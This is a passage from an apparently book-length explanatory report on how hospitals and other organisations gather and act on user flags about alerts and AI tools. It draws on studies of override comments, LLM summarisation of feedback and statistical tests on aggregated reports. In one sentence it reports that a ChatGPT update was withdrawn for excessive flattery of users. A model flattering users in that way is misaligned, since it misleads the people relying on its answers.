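Hospitals had trouble getting staff to report problems long before they had AI. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the US Department of Health and Human Services Office of Inspector General identified harm to Medicare patients from their medical records, then asked the hospitals whether their incident systems contained a report of each event. Staff had reported only 14 per cent of the events. They had not thought of about six in ten as something to report. Another quarter were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time.

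The 14 per cent is a share of harmful events, while a flag rate is a share of all outputs, most of them presumably acceptable, so the two are not directly comparable. A fairer comparison would use the share of faulty outputs that users flag, which can be estimated very roughly for ChatEHR. If summaries received thumbs-down at the same rate as other responses, and all of those went to the half of summaries with two or more unsupported claims, then users flagged about one faulty summary in 80, compared with one harmful event in seven for the incident systems.

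That difference is not surprising, because harm to a patient is much more conspicuous than a wrong date in a summary, and staff have a professional duty to report it. Evans, Berry and colleagues (2006) surveyed doctors and nurses in South Australia for *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting*, and found that they were most likely to report events with immediate results, such as falls, and least likely to report near misses and harm that develops slowly. An AI error that the user catches is a near miss. When Ruth flagged the order for fluids, for example, the dialysis patient was unharmed, so she would have had no injury to point to.

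In the same survey, the most common barrier was lack of feedback after reporting, which 58 per cent of doctors and 62 per cent of nurses named. The eBay customers whom Frik and colleagues interviewed similarly doubted that anyone would read their comments. Both groups were describing their attitudes, so these findings don't prove that answering people makes them report more. But expecting no answer is one cause of silence that the organisation can address without changing the software.

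### Blame and pressure from above

A flag can draw attention to the person who sends it. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse who doubted a sepsis alert about a patient with leukaemia, told the Wall Street Journal in 2023 that she faced disciplinary action if she overrode the alert and was wrong. She faced no comparable risk for following a mistaken alert. A nurse who is 80 per cent sure that an alert is wrong may therefore reasonably decide to say nothing and follow the protocol.

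Managers can create this kind of pressure with good intentions. In the first month of its pilot, Penda noticed that clinicians were leaving many red alerts unresolved. It reviewed the alerts, judged them generally sound, and began telling each clinician what share of their visits ended in red and how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits ending in red fell from 35–40 per cent to 20 per cent, but stayed at 40 per cent among colleagues who could not see the alerts. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult, so the campaign probably helped patients.

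The ranking nevertheless counted every unresolved alert against the clinician, including those the clinician was right to reject. Where the final signal on treatment was red, the independent reviewers found no treatment error in 32 per cent of visits, although pairs of reviewers did not agree especially well. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. That clinician could flag the alert with a thumbs-down, but the visit would still count as red, whereas changing the sensible prescription would have improved the clinician's ranking.

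Reporters found much heavier pressure at naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer. naviHealth managed rehabilitation stays for people with Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the public insurance for older Americans. It used an algorithm, nH Predict, to estimate how long each patient would need in a nursing home. In *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm*, published by the health news site STAT in November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman drew on internal documents and interviews with former employees. They reported that managers had wanted stays to be within 3 per cent of the predicted length and tightened the target to 1 per cent for 2023. Employees who strayed from it risked discipline or dismissal.

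For a predicted stay of 17 days, 1 per cent is about four hours. Even if managers applied the target to an employee's average, giving one patient an extra week would require shorter stays for other patients. An employee who thought a prediction was too short therefore had a personal reason not to say so.

UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict does not determine coverage but is a guide for telling families and care providers what help a patient may need. It said coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. That could be true of the formal rules even if the targets discouraged staff from disagreeing with the tool. The reporting is good evidence about the targets, but it does not show how many employees doubted a prediction and kept quiet, the figure that matters most here.

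A UK Home Office tool discouraged immigration officials from rejecting its recommendations by making rejection more work than acceptance. The tool, Identifying and Prioritising Immigration Cases (IPIC), recommends which case or action an official should take up next. The Guardian's *AI tool could influence Home Office immigration decisions, critics say* (2024) reported on documents about it that the campaign group Privacy International obtained through freedom of information requests. Officials who rejected a recommendation had to tick boxes and write an explanation, while those who accepted one only had to click a button and confirm that other systems were up to date.

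The Home Office described IPIC as a rules-based tool for managing work, and said that a caseworker reviews every recommendation on its merits. It declined to comment on whether the design favoured acceptance. Privacy International feared that officials would rubber-stamp the recommendations because accepting them was much easier than rejecting them.

Asking officials why they disagree has some value, because an investigator needs a written reason, as Daniel's reviewer did. But the Home Office required an explanation only for disagreement. It could also have asked for a sentence on a random sample of acceptances, which would have spread the effort more evenly and shown whether officials were reading the cases they accepted. Without acceptance rates from before and after such a change, nobody can say how much the extra typing influenced decisions.

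### Does asking for feedback make users trust the system less?

One experiment suggests that asking users for feedback can reduce their confidence in a tool, which might make an organisation hesitate to ask for more flags. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust and Impressions of Model Accuracy* (2020), Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan had people review images in which a simulated system had detected objects, and asked some of them to correct its mistakes. Those who gave feedback trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even when it improved in response to the corrections.

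Correcting errors presumably makes people notice and remember them. Whether the loss of trust is harmful depends on how much trust the system deserved. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions would have done better if they had trusted the system less, while a clinician who starts to ignore valid alerts would do worse. The participants were also correcting images as their assigned task, which is very different from clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button once a week on a ward.

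Other experiments are more favourable to user control. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast students' test scores with the help of an imperfect algorithm. People were more willing to rely on the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Unlike an adjustment, though, a flag usually doesn't change the answer at once.

Users may also expect a model to improve without their feedback. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) varied the quality of a model and whether people could give it feedback. When the model was poor, people found it frustrating to see explanations of its reasoning without being able to respond. They also expected the model to correct itself over time, whether or not they had given feedback. A nurse with the same belief could keep dismissing a faulty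 alert and assume that the software was learning from each dismissal.

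## How does a team triage flags and act on them?

A rule-based hospital alert keeps firing under the same conditions, however often users dismiss it, until somebody reads a complaint, works out what is wrong and edits the rule. Rubins and colleagues describe how they organised this work at Mass General Brigham in Boston and Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. They were reporting on their own programme and picked four cases to illustrate it, so their account is better evidence of what such a programme can do than of how often it succeeds.

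### A daily routine for reading comments

Alerts at both hospital groups displayed a smiling, a neutral and a frowning face. Clicking a face opened a browser window with a text box and passed on the details of the alert, the patient and the visit, so the user only had to type the complaint. If the user wrote anything, the software immediately emailed it to the team that maintained the alerts, along with the visit number and the user's name.

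Override comments reached the team more slowly. Each night a program collected the previous day's comments from the records database. The team received them by automated email and read them on working days.

To investigate a comment, a reviewer usually opened the patient's chart to see what was happening when the alert appeared, and then tested the rule. The reviewer checked whether the alert should have fired for this patient, and whether it had reached the right person at the right point in their work. If the chart didn't answer these questions, the team contacted the user or consulted specialists such as nurses or pharmacists. The team then tried to send the user its findings. At Mass General Brigham, the team had two doctors, four senior application coordinators and two data scientists. The doctors also saw patients, and used the feedback links themselves to report problems to their colleagues.

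| | Mass General Brigham | Vanderbilt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different alerts | 876 | 726 | Not published |
| Times an alert fired | 21.3 million | 26.1 million | 47.5 million |
| Comments through the feedback link | 2,033 | 606 | 2,639 |
| Override comments | 393,444 | 229,826 | 623,270 |

At Mass General Brigham, the team spent about an hour each working day reading override comments, plus half an hour on closer clinical review when needed. Between 440 and 600 override comments came in per working day, so if one person did the reading, each comment got six to eight seconds on average. The range is wide because Rubins and colleagues give the study period as 30 months in their abstract, but the dates they state, January 2019 to June 2022, are 41 months apart. The feedback link brought in about two comments a day for either period.

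At that speed, a reader can notice a new kind of complaint but can't check every complaint against a chart. The teams did investigate every written comment that came through the feedback link and every new issue they spotted among the override comments. Rubins and colleagues warn that hospitals with fewer staff may struggle to do the same.

At Mass General Brigham, about two-thirds of the clicks on a face icon came with no text, and the teams did not investigate those. Even with the patient's chart open, a reviewer would have had to guess what the complaint was.

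Some comments were not useful to the team because users had meant them for somebody else. For example, users wrote override comments about metal implants for the MRI staff, but only the alert team received them, and not until the next day, possibly after the scan. The team had nobody to redirect clinical messages, so it told users not to leave them on the feedback page, where it controlled the wording. A few users typed their passwords in the override box, apparently thinking the software was asking for a second signature, and the team had to write a filter to keep the passwords out of its emails.

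### What the comments complained about

The 200 comments that Rubins and colleagues classified suggest several kinds of repair. In 19 per cent, the user said that the alert had fired wrongly, for example because "Lab results were not abnormal". In another 12 per cent, the alert was a false alarm because the relevant fact was in a conversation or a free-text note, where the rule couldn't find it. Correcting the rule may fix the first kind of complaint, but no rule can use a fact that nobody has entered as data.

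Fourteen per cent of comments were about alerts that had reached the wrong person, such as a consultant who was not on the patient's main team. Six per cent came from users who had misunderstood the alert, and another 6 per cent were suggestions for a better display. Five per cent were praise.

Teams can't use these percentages to plan staffing, because the sample gave equal weight to the feedback link and the much busier override box. A team reading everything would probably see a larger share of notes about patients and a smaller share of complaints about alerts.

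### Four repairs

The fastest repair involved an alert for anaesthetists about patients taking monoamine oxidase inhibitors, antidepressants that can interact dangerously with other drugs. Someone who needed a screenshot for a document about the alert changed the rule to fire for every patient over 18, and the changed rule went into the live system by mistake. Users began sending negative comments through the feedback link within minutes of the clinics opening, and the team fixed the rule within four hours of the mistaken release. By then the alert had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters. Since the repair, it has appeared in an average of 1.5 encounters a day.

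The help desk received reports of the same error, but those reports took longer to reach the team. The direct link therefore saved hours, during which thousands more alerts might have appeared. The fault was unusually easy to notice because it affected every adult patient at once. The hospitals also had software that looked for sudden changes in how often alerts fired, which might eventually have detected the fault without any flags.

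An alert about beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart, had a much less obvious fault. It warned anaesthetists when a patient due for heart bypass surgery had not received a beta blocker in the previous 24 hours. A user overrode it and commented that the patient "already received beta blocker". The chart showed two doses of carvedilol, a beta blocker missing from the alert's list. After the team added it, the alert fired 97 per cent less often, so nearly all the earlier warnings had probably been false alarms. Rubins and colleagues do not report how long the fault had lasted, or how many anaesthetists had dismissed the alert without a comment.

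The triage team could correct a list of drugs by itself, but other repairs depended on people with more authority. A committee covering the whole hospital group had set the criteria for the sepsis alerts that users complained about, and the team responded by rewriting the alert text. In the last case, a user at a small community hospital reported that an alert was unhelpful. The alert prompted doctors to restore a patient's "Primary Team" when somebody had removed it, but this hospital was too small to assign patients to teams, so the alert fired for every patient. The triage team learned this only by contacting the user, and then switched the alert off at that hospital with the support of the hospital's leaders.

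Rubins and colleagues left out predictive models because the hospitals had not yet set up equivalent feedback tools for them. Predictive models are harder to repair because there may be no single condition or missing drug to correct. If a sepsis model gives one healthy patient a high score, that may be an expected error from a model whose performance hasn't declined. The hospital can still change the alert's threshold, text or recipients, but one flag seldom justifies retraining the model.

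### Finding faults in cranky comments

While reviewing overrides, a student researcher at Partners HealthCare (now Mass General Brigham) happened to notice that some comments were strikingly angry. This led to *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019), which tested whether such comments could be used to find broken alerts systematically.

The review covered the 120 alert rules that had received at least ten override comments between May 2015 and March 2017. For each rule, one reviewer compared up to 50 comments with the patients' charts and the rule's logic, and a second reviewer checked the conclusion. They called a rule broken if it had fired at least once contrary to its stated logic, and improvable if it had worked as written but did not account for an important fact in the patient's chart. Of the 120 rules, 62 were broken, 13 were improvable and 45 were neither.

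The 75 faulty rules were 27 per cent of all rules that fired in the period. The true share could be higher, because nobody examined the rules with fewer than ten comments. A rule counted as faulty after one wrong firing, so the figure does not mean that 27 per cent of the alerts clinicians saw were wrong.

One broken alert warned of low potassium in patients taking digoxin, a heart drug. It fired even when a patient's potassium was normal if the laboratory had also entered text where the rule expected a number, such as "hemolyzed", which meant that the blood sample had spoiled. Fixing this cut the alerts from 977 a week to 474. Another alert, which recommended cyclosporine blood tests, did not distinguish eye drops from forms of the drug that affect the whole body. One user wrote "NOT ON CYCLOSPORINE" followed by 26 exclamation marks. Excluding eye drops did not noticeably reduce the number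 of alerts, so the fault had probably affected only a small share of patients.

Users responded to an alert recommending beta blockers for heart disease with the comments "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" and "you are stupid". The rule missed carvedilol because it searched for drugs classified as beta blockers, and the database listed carvedilol separately as an alpha/beta blocker. Rubins and colleagues call this a frequent problem. A team that finds carvedilol missing from one alert should therefore check every other alert that looks for beta blockers, rather than wait for complaints about each one.

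An alert can also follow its rule and still serve its users badly. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that prompts nurses to arrange a suicide assessment. It fires when the patient's general problem list includes a diagnosis such as depression, although the reason for admission would be a better guide. The fault is in the specification, so testing the code against that specification would not reveal it.

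Aaron and colleagues also looked for ways to reduce the reading, since the 120 rules had attracted 36,369 comments. They tried three methods of ranking the rules so that the faulty ones would come first:

- The simplest method ranked rules by how often their alerts drew a comment.
- The "cranky comments" method used a hand-made list of words, phrases and punctuation that suggest frustration, and ranked rules by the share of their comments that contained any of them.
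- A statistical classifier learned from comments that a person had marked as worth investigating or not, and ranked rules by the share of comments it judged worth investigating.

| Ranking method | Faulty rules among the top 20 | Chance that a faulty rule ranks above a sound one |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | About 12 | 50 per cent |
| How often alerts drew comments | 8 | 49 per cent |
| Cranky words | 16 | 72 per cent |
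| Trained classifier | 17 | 74 per cent |

The number of comments was useless for finding faulty alerts, perhaps because some sound alerts prompt users to explain an exception. The list of cranky words did almost as well as the classifier and took far less work to set up. These results may overstate how well both methods work, because the reviewers found faults by following up suspicious comments, and a method that picks out suspicious comments will tend to match their findings.

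Partners dropped the classifier because comments averaged only 25 characters and staff could read them all. It kept the word list to highlight comments in the daily email. That seems sensible, because a list of angry words could easily miss a polite remark such as "already received beta blocker".

User comments can reveal a rule that has been wrong since its first day. Automatic monitoring of firing rates may miss such a rule because it can fire at a steady rate. Monitoring can catch sudden changes, such as an alert that starts firing for every adult.

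### Can a language model do the reading?

Staff at Vanderbilt wrote 85,886 comments when overriding alerts in the year from September 2022. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) had two doctors and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, summarise the comments on eight alerts, using up to 500 comments for each alert. Five specialists in decision support then rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them.

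The model's summaries were rated more complete than the doctors', averaging 3.4 against 2.7. Ratings for clarity and accuracy were almost identical. The model's summaries averaged 4.0 for usefulness and the doctors' averaged 3.9. Liu and colleagues also call this difference significant, but it did not meet the significance threshold they had set.

The doctors seem to have lost points partly because reading hundreds of short comments is tedious. Many users had overridden an alert about preventing blood clots because the patient was up and walking. The model listed this reason, but one doctor left it out and the other misread "ambulatory" as meaning an outpatient. However, the model was sometimes too vague to help anyone fix an alert. It gave "specific medical circumstances" as one reason for overrides, whereas a doctor reported a fixable error in an alert that recommended the wrong time for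 a blood test.

A team can easily afford to have a model summarise user comments. Liu and colleagues estimated that summarising a year of comments on 195 alerts would cost $8.17 at late-2023 prices. Newer models should write better summaries, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether the summaries led anyone to repair an alert.

A more serious problem is that a summary of users' reasons can make a fault in an alert look like an ordinary exception. One alert told clinicians to offer naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, to patients at risk. According to GPT-4's summary, users overrode it because the patient already had a prescription. Those prescriptions may have come from another hospital and been impossible for the rule to detect, or the rule may have had the same kind of gap as the beta-blocker alert. The team would have to check some of the charts to find out.

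Automatic sorting can mislabel safety reports as noise. Dai and colleagues studied feedback on a note-drafting tool at a large US hospital system, where 55 of 470 doctors had written 467 comments. Their software grouped comments with similar meanings. On its first pass, it put 148 of them, nearly a third, in a leftover category labelled as noise, even though some clearly described safety problems such as invented information. The researchers removed groups that consisted mainly of praise, sentence fragments or other material unrelated to safety, and ran the software again. The second run produced clearer groups, and GPT-4o's summaries of the comments as a whole also became clearer.

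The largest group in the second pass contained 72 comments about wrong drug names, doses or instructions. The next largest, with 67, concerned sleep medicine and seems to have come mostly from one specialist who left a lot of feedback. A team that ranked the groups by size would have put that doctor's complaints second. The researchers limited each doctor to ten comments, but a sleep group still appeared.

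Language models can also split a comment that raises several issues. For *An LLM Pipeline to Elevate the Clinician Voice*, Liang, Colston and colleagues used a locally run model to analyse comments on 124 AI-written chart summaries at Stanford. The model divided the comments into 331 segments and labelled each by topic and as positive or negative. Clinicians reviewed the categories, some of which turned out to be duplicates. Splitting comments helps with routing, because a doctor may praise the citations, complain about the order of events and report a wrong diagnosis in one message, and these points may need to go to different people.

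For now, the safest arrangement is probably to let a model group the comments and suggest an owner, while a person reads every comment that mentions a dose, a wrong patient or possible harm. That person should also read a random sample of the comments the model set aside.

### Checking whether the user is right

Accepting every flag can damage a working system. The emergency-call centre in Nashville trains new staff with an AI system that plays the caller and marks how well the trainee followed the centre's procedures. Trainees can report errors in the marking. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (Chen and Ma, 2026) covers six months of use, with 190 users and 1,120 training sessions.

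One trainee complained about getting no credit for verifying the caller's address. The recording showed that the trainee had asked for the address, heard "123 Main Street" and moved on without confirming the spelling or checking the cross-streets. In 28.24 per cent of error reports, the evidence similarly showed that the trainee had made the mistake.

The centre therefore has quality-assurance staff check each report before it can join the developers' list of work. They look at the recording, the activity log and the system's reasons for the mark, and compare them with the centre's standards. Chen and Ma argue that the developers would have weakened correct marking if they had simply made the changes trainees asked for.

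The percentage should not be applied to hospitals. The system was grading the people who complained about it, which gave them a reason to blame the software, whereas a nurse who flags a sepsis alert usually isn't being graded by the system. Chen and Ma also do not give the number of reports, so the two decimal places may be much more precise than the evidence allows. In Nashville, reviewers did not trace the other 72 per cent of reports to trainees' mistakes. When the researchers tested the marking method on 1,244 real calls, it agreed with experts about 95 per cent of the time, so it sometimes marked people wrongly. Checking the evidence therefore protects users with valid complaints as well as the system.

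A user can also be wrong about the software and still have found a problem. Chen and Ma attribute the mistaken reports to stress, but the trainee who thought asking for an address was the same as verifying it might have needed a clearer explanation. When a comment showed that a user had misunderstood an alert, Rubins and colleagues counted it as the alert failing to give the right information. Their approach is more useful for triage, since labelling a flag "user error" tends to end the investigation, while asking why the user misunderstood may lead to a better screen.

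The team should test its repair as carefully as it checked the flag. The developer of the note-taking agent Hyperscribe ran new versions on 823 test cases before release and scored the results against criteria written by clinicians. Three versions with revised instructions or structure got median scores of 83 to 84 per cent, no better than the original. The median rose to about 95 per cent only when the developer switched to newer models. A repair could still fix a rare error, such as confusing a patient with a relative, without changing the median. Testing cost about $3,600 per version, and clinicians also spent 919 hours learning to write the criteria and writing them. Shah and colleagues found that error reports made up a shrinking share of users' feedback over the same project. Both the newer models and the repairs that users prompted may have contributed to that decline.

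### What changed after teams acted

By October 2018, Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio had reduced the number of pop-up alerts shown to doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants by 39 per cent, from 7,250 a week to 4,400 (Chaparro, Hussain and colleagues, 2020, *Reducing Interruptive Alert Burden Using Quality Improvement Methodology*). One doctor and two analysts ran the alert team. They found that 25 of the hospital's nearly 170 pop-up alerts produced 90 per cent of the volume, and started with those.

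Override comments helped the team find faults. One alert had fired several hundred times for a single patient because it would stop only when a nurse completed a certain record. Nothing on the doctors' screens explained this, and their comments became obviously frustrated. The team also studied who received each alert and found that some alerts went to radiologists and pathologists, who open many charts but often can't do what the alerts recommend.

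Most of the fall in alerts happened before the hospital added thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in early 2019, so it is not evidence that feedback buttons reduce alerts. By then the team had narrowed the audience for some alerts, rewritten others, switched one off and required a form for every new request, often making several changes at once. Chaparro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which changes mattered most, and the study had no comparison hospital. A drop in the number of patients could also have reduced alerts, but this is less likely because alerts per 1,000 hours of logged-in time fell too.

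Once the buttons were added, users sent 127 responses through them in six months, 89 of them critical, and the team answered them all. One response revealed that emergency doctors were getting an alert meant for doctors on the wards, because the rule checked only where the patient was. Weekly alerts fell again in spring 2019, but the study does not separate the effect of the buttons from that of other changes.

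Fewer alerts are an improvement only if patients don't lose anything important. Chaparro and colleagues checked this for two alerts. After the hospital switched off a reminder to review patients' tobacco history, staff reviewed it as often as before, so the reminder apparently had no effect. After the team changed an alert about signing admission orders, the share of orders signed within 24 hours fell slightly.

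A project at Atrium Health Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center in North Carolina produced an even larger fall but did not check how the change affected patients. The project, described in *Resident-Driven Clinical Decision Support Governance* (2024), began with a survey in which 29 of 115 trainee doctors named their most annoying alerts. One alert recommended a cholesterol test for patients with a suspected heart attack. The hospital's alert committee approved narrower criteria, which required chest pain as well as a raised blood marker and accepted a cholesterol test from the past month instead of the past day. Weekly firings of the alert fell by 97 per cent, from 889 to 27.

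The same percentage meant something different for the beta-blocker alert, where the team had found a missing drug and could explain why the earlier alerts were false. At Wake Forest, the committee had decided that fewer patients should trigger the alert. That may well have been right, but some heart attacks cause no chest pain, and the project did not measure whether any patients missed a test they needed. It also followed the results for only one week. Restricting reminders about heart monitoring to the daytime reduced them from 910 a week to 496, a fall of about 45 per cent, although the published figure is 55.

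### Sorting five flags

The five flags in this table are invented, though some resemble real comments. The deadlines are suggestions, since none of these studies tested a timetable. Severity depends on what could happen if the user is right and nobody acts, because the team has to prioritize flags before it knows which are correct. The likely cause is a first guess for the investigator to check. The replies are what the team might write after its first check.

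| Flag | Severity | Likely cause | Owner | Deadline | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, a nurse, on a sepsis alert: "Dialysis patient. Protocol wants fluids. Unsafe." | High: the next dialysis patient could get the same order | The protocol has no exception for dialysis; the alert itself may be correct | Sepsis committee | Warn the wards the same day; decide on the protocol within a week | "We have warned all wards. The committee meets on Thursday, and we will send you its decision." |
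| Daniel, a child-welfare worker, on a risk score: "Both neglect reports are about the previous tenants." | High: the agency could investigate a family because of other people's history | The software matched records by address | Daniel's supervisor for this family; the data team for the matching | Correct the file before anyone acts on the score; search for similar cases within a week | "We have removed both reports and recalculated the score. We are now checking other families." |
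| A doctor, on an AI-drafted note: "Draft says 50 mg. Patient said 15." | High until somebody checks the final note | The software misheard the number | The hospital's clinical lead for the tool; the developer for the speech recognition | Check the note the same day; tell the developer by the next working day | "Your final note has the correct dose. We have reported the error to the developer." |
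| A doctor, in the override box of an MRI alert: "Implant is MRI compatible." | High if the scanning staff are waiting for this information | The doctor expected the scanning staff to see the comment | The scanning staff for this patient; the alert team for the box | Before the scan | "The scanning staff cannot see this box. Please call them now." |
| A radiologist, on a medication reminder: "Why do I get this? I only read scans." | Low | The rule includes every doctor who opens the chart | Alert team | Two weeks | "You are right. We have removed radiologists from this alert." |

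A hospital that collects override comments overnight could easily miss the deadline for the MRI comment. The best fix would be a label on the comment box saying that the scanning staff can't see what users type there, so that the next doctor calls them instead.

The radiologist's flag could also be more serious than it looks. Chaparro and colleagues found alerts that mistakenly weren't reaching some of the doctors who needed them. Before closing this flag, the alert team should check that the patient's own doctors are getting the reminder.

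## What can many flags show together, and which errors do they miss?

When a user wrote that a patient had "already received beta blocker", the alert team could check this against the chart and the rule's drug list. One flag about a risk score is seldom enough to show whether the model is wrong. If a score is well calibrated, about 20 per cent of patients with a predicted risk of 20 per cent turn out to have the condition. The other 80 per cent don't, so a nurse who flags one of them as a false alarm can be right about the patient without having found a fault in the model.

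The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model produces about six false alarms for every true alert. Suppose it issues alerts for ten dialysis patients and nurses flag all ten as false. If the model works as well for dialysis patients as for everyone else, ten false alerts in a row would happen by chance about 21 per cent of the time (six-sevenths to the power of ten). Thirty in a row would happen about 1 per cent of the time, so a hospital that sees thirty should check whether the model is treating signs of kidney failure as signs of sepsis.

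Thirty flags are not enough by themselves, because nobody flags a correct alert. If the model alerted on 35 dialysis patients and 30 of them did not have sepsis, it gave six false alerts for every correct one, which is its usual ratio. The team therefore has to look up the total number of alerts in the log before it can interpret the flags.

### Turning reports into an evaluation

Dai, Raji and colleagues first proposed a general scheme for finding such patterns in 2025, and describe it in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026). Anyone in a defined population can report a bad experience with a specific system. An administrator combines the reports over time to evaluate the system, and acts when the combined result meets a certain condition. The population may be much wider than the end users, since it can include patients, loan applicants or a chatbot user's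 relatives.

| System | Who may report | Who collects reports | What a report contains | Pattern that leads to action | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines (existing US scheme) | Patients, health professionals and manufacturers | Two federal health agencies | The vaccine, the side effect and the patient's age and sex | A side effect appears more often than its usual rate | Further research and public notice |
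| A bank's loan algorithm (hypothetical) | Loan applicants | A non-profit organisation | Demographic details and a claim of discrimination | One group suffers disproportionate harm | Gathering evidence for a legal case |
| A hospital's note-drafting tool | Staff who use it | The hospital | A comment, the draft and its edits | The tool keeps making one kind of clinical error | Guidance for staff and feedback to the developer |

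What happens to the flags depends a good deal on who administers the reporting system. A developer has the most data and can repair the tool, but it can also ignore the findings or keep them private. An outside group can go to the press or the courts, but it sees little beyond the reports and may run out of money. A hospital can change how staff use the tool but usually can't change the tool itself.

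This scheme requires analysing reports together as well as collecting them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. Dai, Raji and colleagues argue that this focus on single complaints leaves the bureau's data underused, and that academic researchers have found worrying trends by analysing the complaints together.

Social media posts sometimes bring many flags together by accident. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to the model behind ChatGPT about a week after releasing it, because users had posted many examples of its excessive flattery. The posts spread because the fault affected nearly everyone and the examples were funny. Reports of an error that affects a few hundred families in a welfare database are unlikely to spread that way.

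### Testing whether one group suffers more

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) look for signs that a system harms some groups more than others by testing whether a group accounts for more of the reports than its size would predict. They designed the test for reports from affected people, but it can also be used on staff flags if each flag records whom the output was about.

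Suppose Daniel's agency suspects that its risk tool makes more errors about families who have recently moved. The agency would take these steps:

1. List the groups to watch, and use the tool's logs to find each group's share of all scored families, *s*. Recently moved families make up 10 per cent, so *s* is 0.1.
2. Choose a factor, β, by which a group must exceed its share before the agency will act. Here β is 1.5, so the agency is looking for a group that makes up more than 15 per cent of reports in the long run.
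3. After each report, update the total number of reports, *t*, and the number about each group, *k*.
4. Raise an alarm about a group as soon as its count reaches the threshold:

*k* ≥ β*st* + ½ √( 2.07 *t* · ln( *m*(2 + log₂ *t*)² / α ) )

The term β*st* is the number of reports the group would contribute if it exceeded its share by exactly the chosen factor. The square root adds a margin for chance, where *m* is the number of groups and α is the highest acceptable probability of ever raising a false alarm about any of them.

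The margin must be wide because the agency checks the count after every report. An ordinary significance test is designed for a single check, and someone who repeats it hundreds of times will probably get a significant result by chance. With ten groups and α at 10 per cent, the agency would raise an alarm if recently moved families accounted for 13 of the first 20 reports, 37 of the first 100 or 221 of the first 1,000. Based on their share of all families, the expected counts would be 2, 10 and 100.

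A second version of the test works like a series of bets and often needs fewer reports. The agency starts with one imaginary token for each group and bets that the next report will be about that group. Each report multiplies the tokens by 1 + λ(*x* − β*s*), where *x* is 1 if the report is about the group and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, from 0 to 1. When λ is 1, a report about a recently moved family multiplies the tokens by 1.85, and any other report multiplies them by 0.85.

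If the group makes up at most 15 per cent of reports, these bets don't gain tokens on average, and the probability of ever turning one token into 100 is at most 1 in 100. The agency raises an alarm at *m*/α tokens. Here that is 100, so the risk of a false alarm across ten groups is at most 10 per cent. The method adjusts λ after each report, based on how earlier bets turned out.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried both versions on real US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and set β at 2. With the reports in their original order, the betting test raised an alarm about men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and about boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. The threshold formula needed 69 reports for the men and 530 for the boys. The researchers knew in advance which side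 effect to look for, so this is evidence that the test can quickly confirm a suspicion. A hospital would still need some way to form that suspicion in the first place.

They also simulated complaints from mortgage applicants whom three large lenders had refused, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age, to find groups in which lenders often refused applicants with healthy finances. With β at 1.2, the betting test needed about 400 to 640 complaints on average to raise an alarm, depending on which applicants were most likely to complain. With β at 1.8, it needed about 4,600 to 16,400. The test raised alarms sooner when applicants with weak finances complained most, but in the groups it then identified, lenders had refused applicants with healthy finances less often.

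### The wait for five flags

Few alerts attract even 61 flags. In a study lasting years at Mass General Brigham, the feedback link drew an average of 2.3 comments per alert rule. A team there could run a group test only by pooling many alerts or including override comments.

If a fault appears in *N* outputs a day and users flag each one with probability *p*, the team can expect *Np* flags a day and will wait an average of 5/(*Np*) days for the fifth flag. At Mass General Brigham, users clicked a face icon, with or without a comment, on roughly 0.03 per cent of alerts, and typed an override comment on nearly 2 per cent.

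| Faulty outputs a day | Wait for five flags at *p* = 0.03 per cent | Wait for five flags at *p* = 2 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,667 days (over four and a half years) | 25 days |
| 100 | 167 days | 2.5 days |
| 1,000 | 17 days | 6 hours |

This assumes that both numbers stay constant, that users act independently, and that the team recognises that all five flags concern one fault. The wait also varies by chance. With 100 faulty outputs a day and the lower flag rate, the fifth flag would arrive between day 66 and day 305 nine times out of ten. Users probably flag faulty outputs more often than sound ones, so real waits may be shorter than the hospital-wide averages imply. Conspicuous faults surface much faster, as with the antidepressant alert that a team repaired within four hours.

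Users see an average of 5/*p* faulty outputs before the fifth flag, however many appear each day. That is about 16,700 at the lower rate and 250 at the higher one. A large hospital will therefore discover a fault sooner than a small one, but about as many faulty outputs will have reached its staff by then. Making flags easier to send reduces this number, and so does investigating after fewer flags. For a dangerous instruction such as the one Ruth flagged, one flag should be enough to start an investigation.

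### When one group's errors draw more flags

Users may also be more likely to flag errors about one group than about another. In an invented example, a welfare agency scores equal numbers of families in groups A and B, but caseworkers flag 10 per cent of the wrong scores for group A and 5 per cent of those for group B.

| What is really happening | Wrong scores, A and B | Flags, A and B | What the flags suggest |
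|---|---|---|---|
| The tool treats both groups alike | 100 and 100 | 10 and 5 | The tool is worse for A |
| The tool is twice as bad for B | 100 and 200 | 10 and 10 | The tool treats both groups alike |

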